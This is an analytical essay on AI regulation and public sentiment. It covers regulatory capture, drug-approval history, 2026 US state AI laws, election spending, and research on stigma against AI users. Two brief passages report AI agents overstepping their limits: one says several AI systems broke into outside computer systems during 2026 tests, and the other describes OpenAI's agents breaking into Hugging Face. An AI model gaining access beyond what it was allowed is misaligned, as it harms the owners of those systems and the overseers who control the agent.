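A regulator can also keep tightening without serving any industry. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grew during wars and depressions and shrank afterwards, but not to its former size. By then people were used to the new powers, and both the agencies that held them and the groups that benefited defended them. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) summarises a similar pattern on a smaller scale, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's model of a moral panic, in which alarm over a minor incident leads to new laws or surveillance that often outlast the alarm.

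Governments also grow in quiet times, so it is hard to tell how much of their size is due to past crises. The growth can also be reversed, though this can take decades. The Civil Aeronautics Board had restricted competition among airlines for 40 years when Congress freed them to choose their own routes and fares in 1978, and the board closed a few years later.

The public also tends to blame regulators when a product they approved does visible harm, but not when people miss out on a product's benefits. It would likewise blame a leader for a failed launch of superintelligence but not for a late one. Critics say this uneven blame has made the US nuclear regulator too cautious, but researchers have measured the effect most thoroughly for medicines.

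### What drug approval shows

In 1961 doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative on sale in many countries, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it, Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked, in addition to showing that they were safe.

The economist Sam Peltzman published an influential study of the law in 1973. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to calculate how many would have appeared without the law, and he attributed the whole shortfall to it. He also found little sign that the law had kept useless drugs off the market. He estimated that it harmed patients overall as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases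 would have.

Other researchers think he blamed the law for too much. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain in 1978. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research fell about sixfold in the United States, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, where companies did not face the 1962 law at home. American rules might explain the remaining halving. The FDA's review of drugs approved before 1962 also found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective, which suggests that the old system had let through a lot of waste.

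The FDA later became faster. AIDS activists protested at its headquarters in 1988 to demand quicker access to treatments, and in 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. In the same year Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, although FDA officials disputed their data. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported that between 2001 and 2010 the FDA took a median of 322 days to approve a new drug, compared with 366 for its European counterpart.

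If the FDA was too cautious after 1962, it stayed that way for about 30 years and changed once dying patients organised. People can't know whether a future AI system might cure them, so they are less likely to protest. But AI companies have plenty of money to advertise the benefits of AI, and drug companies played a similar role.

The right amount of caution also depends on the product. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm from approving a useless drug against the harm from rejecting a good one. They concluded that the FDA's usual statistical standard was far too strict for quickly fatal cancers and slightly too lax for some milder diseases. The FDA can withdraw a drug that proves harmful, but people might not be able to withdraw a superintelligence that had escaped their control. A delay that would be excessive for a cancer drug could therefore be reasonable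 for AI.

### What researchers have found about AI so far

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 to learn what capture of AI policy would look like. The experts were mostly in the United States and included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered what regulation should achieve, what companies wanted from it, and how companies tried to get it.

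Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said AI companies had not yet earned enough from their products to need such protection. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run might cost a billion dollars.

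In 15 interviews, the experts mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss. They mentioned lobbying or other direct advocacy in 13. Donations came up as important in only four. A former congressional staffer said companies liked to argue about technical details because they knew far more of them than anyone in government.

The sample was small and not random, so the counts show what well-placed people were worried about but don't measure how much influence companies had. The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. One expert predicted that companies would hire more former officials once there were rules to interpret. The AI industry has also become much richer since then.

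In a newer, broader study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 methods that can lead to capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that there is too much red tape and that the national interest is at stake. Companies usually make all three arguments to get lighter rules.

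Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs, and the details confirm this. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two people labelled each article separately and agreed completely on just 21 of the 100, then settled the rest by discussion. The study's list of capture methods is also so broad that it includes ordinary boasting about a product.

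### The charge that leading labs want to shut out rivals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. The investor Marc Andreessen answered a month later in *Why AI Will Save the World*, using Yandle's terms. The Baptists, he wrote, were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were company heads who hoped for a government-protected cartel. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying that would leave a few companies in control. In October 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

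The accusers had commercial interests too. Meta was giving away AI models that competed with OpenAI's, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. For this reason, Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some accusations from within the industry. But the accusers could be right even if they stand to gain.

The argument about regulatory capture is most convincing for open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make a model work) so that anyone can run them. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall the model or monitor how people use it. A law requiring every developer to monitor use could therefore effectively ban open models without mentioning them, while companies that keep their models on their own servers could comply.

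Luccioni and LaCroix see a different kind of self-interest. They think warnings of catastrophe work as marketing because they make the product seem powerful, and that companies use the excitement to obtain capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight. They also call the heads and major investors of the leading labs the main promoters of these warnings, which overlooks Bostrom, PauseAI and most of the people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence. And if the companies want looser oversight, they are not mainly seeking strict rules to keep out rivals.

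Anthropic's Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups are among the company's most important customers and that the California law it had supported exempts smaller developers. The exemption is the stronger argument, because the companies that buy from Anthropic are not the ones that compete with it.

### Who supported the laws of 2024 to 2026

In 2024, California's legislature approved a bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which suggests that the leading labs did not want strict rules as a barrier to competition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said it set strict standards based on model size without enough regard for where people used the models.

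On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two narrower laws. SB 813 lets the state designate independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both, arguing that California was setting its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported both, but it announced its support only on the day Newsom signed them, after the legislature had passed the bills, so it is very unlikely that OpenAI created them.

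Neither law requires AI companies to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, although an audit may reduce a company's legal liability. But AB 1405 does require auditors to register before they can do the work, which resembles the occupational licensing that Stigler studied. Established auditors could one day press for stricter entry requirements and more compulsory audits, whatever the AI companies want.

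Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, pay an independent auditor each year to check that they follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) lists the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The Chamber of Progress's partners include Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen's firm, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Google and Amazon are the kind of large, established companies that Stigler's theory predicts would welcome a barrier, so at the least the industry did not agree that SB 315 was one.

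Anthropic helped shape the bill. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, legislators drew on requests from Anthropic, a safety group, a state agency and Senate Republicans when they amended it, and the amendments delayed the main deadline from 2027 to 2028. One of Wei's interviewees had predicted that large companies would try to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them. SB 315 fits that prediction fairly well, since OpenAI and Anthropic already publish safety plans. But competitors can write their own plans, and *Show Your Work* says many existing ones are too vague to audit, so the more likely failure is that the bill demands too little.

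On 9 September, OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, proposed common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He wrote that the rules should cover only the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems, sparing start-ups, and should not become a disguised policy against open models. Only five months earlier, OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reported.

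OpenAI's national plan leaves more room for capture than the state laws do. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that several of the dangers in question have no agreed tests, and that under the plan a federal agency would develop them later with the companies it would test. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* says the proposal includes evaluation gates that a model must pass before release. Companies that help design these evaluations will probably know how to pass them. Lehane expects open models to approach today's frontier. If Congress set a fixed capability threshold at that level, those models would reach it too and fall under the law, even if the law's sponsors had promised to exempt them.

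### What the thresholds mean for small companies

The effect on competition depends heavily on which companies the rules cover. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the third state law built on one template, after California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts the heaviest duties only on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois uses the same revenue threshold for its audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

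Suppose that complying costs $5 million a year, an invented figure. That is 1% of revenue for a developer just over the limit, but 0.025% for one with $20 billion in revenue. It would be a quarter of revenue for a start-up with $20 million, but a company that small is exempt. Such rules therefore favour giants over medium-sized rivals, though probably not by enough to decide who survives, and they have little effect on small companies.

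The calculation threshold gives less lasting protection. Barnett estimates that 10²⁶ calculations cost about $100 million at 2023 prices. If the price halves every two and a half years, they will cost about $6 million in 2033, and many small companies could then train a model that large. The revenue limit would still shield them from the audits. If a legislature removed that limit, perhaps after an accident involving a small developer, it would extend the audits from the largest companies to much of the industry.

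### What the industry's election money was for

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, on opposing sides. The larger fund, Leading the Future, had $125 million from donors including Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival group, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, but the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that its global policy chief helped conceive the group.

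The main dispute was over who should write the rules, not whether to ban AI. Leading the Future wanted a single national system in place of differing state laws. Its opponents wanted stronger safeguards and the right of states to impose their own. Voters would have learned little about this from the advertisements, since Leading the Future had planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and might not mention AI at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

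By 20 October, Leading the Future had spent about $34 million on federal races, and the groups favouring stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* takes these figures from CNBC's count of official filings. They are approximate, because they add up to less than CNBC's total of $78.5 million.

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written the RAISE Act. An Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost 39% to 35%. Several of Leading the Future's riskier candidates lost in November, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

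Two wealthy interests spent against each other, and the one that wanted stricter rules spent slightly more. This differs somewhat from the situation Stigler described, in which a concentrated interest faces a public too scattered to compete. However, both sides were funded largely by people who make money from AI, so neither can be expected to speak for the public when the public's interests differ from those of the funders. The threat of spending may also matter more than the results, because a legislator who has seen $8 million spent in a colleague's district may decide not to regulate AI.

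### Where influence has loosened the rules

The EU's AI Act was due to place duties on many "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days before that date postponed these duties to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Birhane and colleagues accuse the European Commission of uncritically adopting the industry's call to simplify the Act. The Commission also acted because the technical standards companies needed were late. The same law added bans, including one on AI-generated intimate imagery, so legislators were still interested in regulating.

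In the United States, companies and the White House have focused on stopping states from regulating AI. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Donald Trump then ordered federal lawyers to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override the state laws, a plan that Leading the Future's sister organisation supports, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

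Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, can tighten regulation if the national rule is strict enough. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws. Pre-emption also has a drawback for people who fear overshoot. No state could show by example that a harsh national rule was unnecessary, just as no country could do so under a worldwide ban.

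New York's legislature originally included compulsory audits in the RAISE Act, but they were dropped during months of negotiation that, according to *Show Your Work*, the industry heavily influenced. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), described the accord as self-policing, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI had said 20 days earlier that the situation called for more than voluntary commitments.

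None of this proves capture as Wei and colleagues define it, since people disagree about whether later or lighter rules leave the public better off. But when industry influence has visibly changed an AI rule, it has usually delayed the rule or made it more lenient. So far, this is the opposite of the permanent restriction Bostrom fears.

### Signs of a ratchet

Some recent measures look like the start of a ratchet. Several AI systems broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026, and proposals for emergency powers followed. A bipartisan House bill would let federal regulators slow, suspend or shut down a dangerous system, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Newsom issued an executive order nine days after signing California's auditing laws. The order moved some of their deadlines up by about a year and raised the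 possibility of placing verifiers inside AI companies and of a "kill switch" that the state would check.

States also copy one another's rules and add to them. Illinois used California's template and added mandatory audits. Lehane welcomes this process, which he calls "reverse federalism", and hopes Congress will eventually adopt the result. He also says a common standard should not freeze the requirements. Since he expects AI to become more dangerous, he presumably means they should get stricter.

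It is too early to call this a ratchet in Higgs's sense. His theory is about what remains after an emergency, whereas these measures are only weeks or months old and AI systems are still becoming more capable. Rules that tighten as a danger grows are not overshoot. The shutdown powers and compulsory audits would be overshoot if they continued unchanged after the danger receded, perhaps because researchers had learned to control the systems reliably.

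Congress limited this problem at the FDA by making the 1992 law that let the agency collect fees expire every five years, so legislators, drug companies and patient groups must renegotiate the deadlines that come with the money. Each renewal also gives the companies a chance to press for leniency, and the fees make the agency financially dependent on the businesses it oversees. A similar sunset clause for AI would make rules that only get tighter less likely, but each renewal would give the industry another chance to capture the regulator.

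## How stigma could become an orthodoxy

Nobody can repeal a taboo the way legislators can amend a pause or courts can overrule a regulator. Bostrom feared in 2023 that a stigma on AI might one day stop people from saying anything positive about it. Social scientists have worked out how an orthodoxy can take hold even when most people privately disagree with it.

### How a majority can fall silent

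In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran treats preference falsification, or pretending to hold views one doesn't, as a trade-off. People who say what they think can lose friends or a promotion, but most people also dislike pretending. The penalty for honesty grows as more people publicly take the other side, so each person who gives in makes it harder for the next one to hold out.

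Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people in an office of 100 sincerely oppose AI and 60 support it. Supporters who speak up face disapproval from each colleague who publicly opposes AI, but they also dislike pretending. The supporter who minds pretending least will speak up only if there are at most 30 public opponents, the next only if there are at most 31, and so on up to 89. At first 40 people oppose AI openly, so the ten supporters with limits below 40 pretend to agree with them. That makes 50 apparent opponents, so ten more supporters give in. After six rounds everyone in the office publicly opposes AI, although 60 of them still privately support it.

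The silence can end faster than it formed. If a new manager halves the penalty for honesty to about 50 units, the 40 supporters willing to bear a penalty that large speak up. Only 60 people now seem opposed, so the penalty drops to about 30 and the other 20 supporters speak up too. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on one person. He imagined a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, one person would start and nobody would join.

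The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, a difference an opinion poll could hardly detect. Public condemnation of AI could spread in the same way, if people joined in once enough of their colleagues had. Mild poll results would then be weak evidence that no taboo was coming, and a taboo that looked solid might collapse after a few people defied it.

The same flexibility makes these models poor forecasting tools. Researchers can rarely measure thresholds before a cascade, and afterwards they can find thresholds that fit almost any outcome. Both models also assume that people care about the opinion of one group, but a programmer whose friends despise AI may work for a company that rewards using it.

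### How repetition makes a risk seem larger

Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this thinking to public fears in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They began with the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind. An availability cascade usually starts with a striking event. People talk about it, so examples become easier to recall and the danger seems more probable. Those who know little about the subject adopt what others appear to believe, and those who doubt the danger keep quiet or play along to protect their reputations. Everyone else then hears fewer reasons for doubt.

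Kuran and Sunstein count the American scare over Alar among the costly errors. In 1989 a television programme warned that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, could cause cancer in children. Many parents stopped buying apples, and within months the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for use on food. But the Environmental Protection Agency continued to classify Alar as a probable cause of cancer, so even this standard example of overreaction is open to dispute.

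The theory doesn't treat every cascade as a mistake. Relying on other people's apparent beliefs is reasonable for someone with little information, and Kuran and Sunstein say that campaigns to start cascades often help by forcing a neglected problem into public debate. One of their examples is the struggle for black civil rights. They also note that anyone can try to start a cascade, including companies, which publicise unusually large damages awards to build support for limiting lawsuits.

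The availability heuristic can also lead people to neglect a danger. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2009) notes that people tend to take too few precautions when no relevant event comes to mind. AI has never caused an extinction, so this theory predicts that the public will underrate the danger that worries Bostrom most, at least until films or a serious accident supply an example. The cures that might be lost by delaying AI are just as hard to picture. Sunstein argued in *Precautions against What?* (2005) that precautions carry risks of their own, and that the heuristic often determines which risks people notice.

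Andreessen, the investor who accused AI companies of wanting a government-protected cartel, wrote in a post titled *Availability Cascades* that the idea was the most important he had come across in 20 years. He introduced it with a quotation about politicians who frighten the public with imaginary hobgoblins. But the theory applies equally to enthusiasm. Investors who hear about AI's promise from every side may also believe in it because others do, or hide their doubts to avoid looking foolish.

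As a remedy, Kuran and Sunstein proposed a public database of scientific information on risks and better protection for civil servants from sudden public demands. An AI regulator with that protection might resist a panic, but it would also hear less from the public and proportionally more from the industry, which would make it easier to capture.

### Whether opponents would change their minds

A stigma would last longer if people came to see AI as wrong in itself, because good results would then do little to weaken it. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues looked for this shift, called moralisation, in four studies for their working paper *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*.

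Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a paper that begins with an analysis of moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. According to the summary, AI was slightly more moralised in the headlines than vaccines and genetically modified food. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Headlines reflect how journalists write, and readers may not share their tone.

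The team then surveyed representative samples of Americans about AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on the application. Most opponents said they would stay opposed even if it proved safe and beneficial. Most also said that using it would be wrong everywhere, regardless of how much it was used. Psychologists treat these answers as signs of moral conviction.

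Most of these opponents expect to stay opposed when asked to imagine that the technology is safe and useful. An earlier version of the paper found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companions and legal tools, but not for the fourth application. Opponents were also a minority to begin with. If just over half of them would never change their minds, they would make up about 3% of the public for the least opposed use and 22% for the most opposed.

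Answers to hypothetical questions may also overstate how firm people's views are. Someone who distrusts AI companies may hear "if it proved safe" as "if the companies told you it was safe". Others may say that nothing would change their minds to show how strongly they feel.

The researchers therefore invited participants back 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, and gave them a task that AI could help with. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. If someone with an average score used it 50 times, someone one standard deviation above would still use it about 29 times. The difference persisted for more than a year and a half, which shows that the same people remained the most reluctant, though everyone could have become more willing to use AI in the meantime.

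Attitudes to the four applications were also correlated closely enough that the researchers could explain them with a single underlying factor. They read this factor as a general moral sentiment about AI, though broad distrust of the companies that sell AI could also produce it. They noted that people who moralised AI usually gave practical reasons for their opposition. The summary on Marginal Revolution goes too far in suggesting that someone who offers one refutable reason after another is feeling rather than thinking. A person can have several reasons for a view, and losing an argument about one of them need not change it.

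Other evidence suggests a more practical public. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites research in which people judged AI by weighing its risks and benefits, and the perceived benefits counted for more. The two findings are compatible if most people weigh costs and benefits while a smaller group refuses to. Oldemburgo de Mello did her research in Michael Inzlicht's laboratory, and he makes that point in his introduction to her essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), where he calls the people who moralise AI a minority, however loud.

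### The social price of using AI

Even people with no moral objection to AI may think less of someone who uses it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this with 4,439 participants. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

In the first study, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues and managers to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to mention the tool. In the second study, 1,215 people read about employees who had received help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other two groups. The employee's age, sex and occupation made no difference.

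In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then acted as managers and chose whom to hire, knowing that their own pay depended on the candidate's performance. Managers who never used AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who used it frequently tended to prefer candidates who used it daily.

In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged applicants for either a manual job, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. AI users looked like a worse fit for the manual job, particularly to people who did not use AI. For the digital job, participants rated AI users slightly higher than other applicants.

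In an earlier poster on this research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) attributed the penalty to the difficulty of knowing who deserves the credit. If a tool makes a task easier, a good result is weaker evidence of the worker's effort and skill. If this explanation is right, observers are guessing about ability, and better information could correct their guesses. All the participants judged strangers from short descriptions, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker among colleagues who know each other.

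Other researchers have found similar penalties. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) gave reviewers identical computer code. Reviewers who believed an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that people are also less inclined to help colleagues they think depend on AI.

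In 13 experiments reported by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann in 2025, people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than someone who did not. In one, students' trust in a professor who had used AI for grading dropped by about 16%. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory did not remove the effect. People who liked technology also lost trust, but less of it. Trust fell even more when a third party exposed the AI use.

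Some evidence suggests that stigma against AI use may not fade as people get used to AI. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people looked at advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, although younger people generally use chatbots more.

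People often react more to the AI label than to the work itself. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated the same advice as less effective and less authentic when told that it came from ChatGPT. In *A moral Turing test*, participants showed no overall preference for moral arguments written by humans, but they were less likely to agree with arguments they believed a machine had written. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) found that automatically suggested replies made people in a conversation seem closer and more cooperative, unless the other person suspected them of using the suggestions. Useful AI may therefore spread quietly while its reputation stays poor.

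### What people hide

The trust experiments help to explain why workers hide their use of AI. If exposure does twice as much damage as disclosure, a worker who cares only about reputation would do better to say nothing as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people generally prefer others to disclose their AI use. But if they also trust others less for disclosing it, they encourage concealment.

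*Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, also links the penalty to concealment. Reif began her research after employees at several organisations told her they hesitated to use AI because of how others might react. *Why Hide AI Use?* covers the same problem in marketing, where fear of making a bad impression may be especially strong because clients and managers judge creative work subjectively.

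The blogger Vivian Voss interprets hidden AI use as pluralistic ignorance, in which each person does something privately and wrongly believes that others do not. This would fit Kuran's model well, but Setionago describes a study that found nearly the reverse, with people heavily overestimating how much others rely on AI compared with themselves. People who think everybody uses AI may still hide their own use, perhaps because they want credit for working without help.

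People who hide their use of AI may also not be hiding their opinion of it. A copywriter might conceal using a chatbot from a client only because the contract forbids it, and still praise AI freely to friends. To identify an orthodoxy, researchers would need to know whether people conceal favourable views of AI.

Researchers could use a list experiment, a standard method for sensitive opinions. One random group sees four harmless statements and reports only how many it agrees with. A second group does the same with those four plus "I think AI does more good than harm". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.5, about 50% of people agree with the extra statement, although nobody has had to admit it. If only 35% said so when asked under their own names, about 15% of people would be hiding that view. The experiments on AI at work measured what people think of AI users, so they can show a stigma but not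 how many people misstate their opinions because of it.

The evidence that AI optimists censor themselves is mostly anecdotal. Inzlicht, introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), complained that otherwise smart people "lose their minds" when someone says something appreciative about AI. Luccioni and LaCroix report that American students have booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, and a speaker who expects boos may well leave AI out. But there is no general taboo on AI optimism yet. Inzlicht also says he talks about the moralisation research at conferences all the time, and the heads of AI companies constantly praise their products.

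### Art, publishing and universities

The pressure is strongest in the arts. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study of visual artists in which 99% of those polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all. We can't tell from these figures how much of the dislike is sincere, but artists have obvious reasons for it. Companies have trained image generators on their work and used AI to justify cutting their jobs.

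Mere suspicion of using AI can also damage a writer's career. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, accused authors have lost book deals, places on prize lists and even jobs. The accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and new writers without a recognisable style are especially vulnerable. AI-writing detectors are unreliable and tend to misjudge non-native speakers. OpenAI withdrew its own detector because it was so inaccurate.

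False accusations can strengthen a taboo. When editors can't reliably identify AI writing, defending AI may look suspicious, so a cautious author has a reason to condemn it loudly. If the tests were reliable, authors who didn't use AI would have little to fear and could defend those who did. This is a guess about motives, but Kuran described this sort of pressure.

Some employers instead pressure their staff to use AI. Artists at video game companies have reported that their employers force them to use AI tools, and companies elsewhere have monitored how much AI their staff use and penalised those who use too little. An employee who privately thinks the tools are useless may keep quiet, which is also preference falsification.

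Universities have not settled on whether to encourage or discourage students' use of AI. Luccioni and LaCroix accuse them of promoting AI throughout their courses while punishing students who use it for coursework. They cite Ohio State University, which has a programme to make students fluent in AI. A student there might be praised in one class and disciplined in another for similar behaviour. That is unfair to the student, but a university with such contradictory rules cannot be enforcing an orthodoxy.

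### Whether AI companies feed the panic

Luccioni and LaCroix regard AI companies' warnings of catastrophe as marketing. In their November 2026 paper, they argue that these warnings reverse the usual pattern of a moral panic. In Cohen's model, journalists and politicians direct the alarm at an unpopular group, such as drug users or suspected communists. In the paper's account of AI, the people who sell the technology raise the alarm, and the villain is an imaginary, all-powerful version of their own software.

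Much of their argument rests on the vagueness of the word "AI", which covers chatbots, small programs that monitor wildlife, data centres and machines that do not exist. They argue that a protester who attacks "AI" as a single force helps the companies, because it makes their products seem more powerful and independent than they are and draws attention away from the people who decided to build them. They say that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, talk of "rogue" software made a company's security failure look like an unpredictable quirk of the machine.

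That is a fair warning about responsibility, but the incident also counts against calling the fear a panic, because the agents did break into another company's systems. OpenAI can be to blame for that, and the behaviour can also be a reason to worry about more capable agents. Whether public fear is excessive depends on how large the danger is, and Luccioni and LaCroix mostly assume that talk of extinction is inflated.

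They also do not measure how far company warnings cause public hostility, and the timing of the headlines points to another cause. Moral language jumped after ChatGPT's launch, before company heads signed the best-known warnings in 2023. The sudden arrival of a product that could write essays and imitate artists is a simpler explanation for the initial jump, although warnings may have added to it later.

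If their account is right, fear of AI makes a permanent ban less likely in one way, because it attracts investors and gives company experts more influence, which would speed up AI development. But opposition to a vaguely defined enemy can also become indiscriminate. The small predictive programs that climate scientists find most useful are also called AI, so they could acquire the bad reputation of the chatbots that people resent. The single factor that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found fits this worry, but opposition in their surveys ranged from 6% to 44%, which suggests that people still distinguish between uses.

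### From disapproval to a taboo

Disapproval of AI users could become a taboo across society only if people who use AI joined in condemning it, or at least stopped defending it. Many people dislike AI and use it anyway. After the 2026 elections, The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, argued that such voters are clear that they want a better bargain, as Americans once did from the railway barons, and that their anger could improve the technology's future.

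This combination makes it easier to restrict AI companies and harder to make AI taboo. Someone who relies on a chatbot can vote for strict rules without embarrassment, but would find it awkward to shame a colleague for using one. Smoking shows how far a stigma can go without a ban. Cigarettes are still legal, but the share of American adults who smoke has fallen from about 42% in 1965 to just over 10%, and many people now strongly disapprove of smoking. That change took decades and depended on overwhelming evidence of harm.

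Regular use may weaken the stigma further. In the experiments by Reif and colleagues, people who often used AI were less likely to consider other users lazy, and the penalty disappeared when AI clearly suited the job. If these differences come from experience with AI, the penalty should shrink as more people use it. But people who disapprove of AI may avoid it, and then its spread would do less to change their minds. The doctors' advertisements and the persistent reluctance of people who moralise AI are reasons not to count on familiarity alone to weaken the stigma.

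Polarisation seems more likely than a single orthodoxy, because people mostly respond to those around them. Kuran and Sunstein expected many cascades to stay within a region, a profession or a circle of activists. If Granovetter's two crowds were professions whose members watched only their own colleagues, all 100 people in the first would condemn AI, but only one in the second would. A poll of both would show 101 out of 200 opposed, so the country would look evenly divided even though each profession was almost unanimous.

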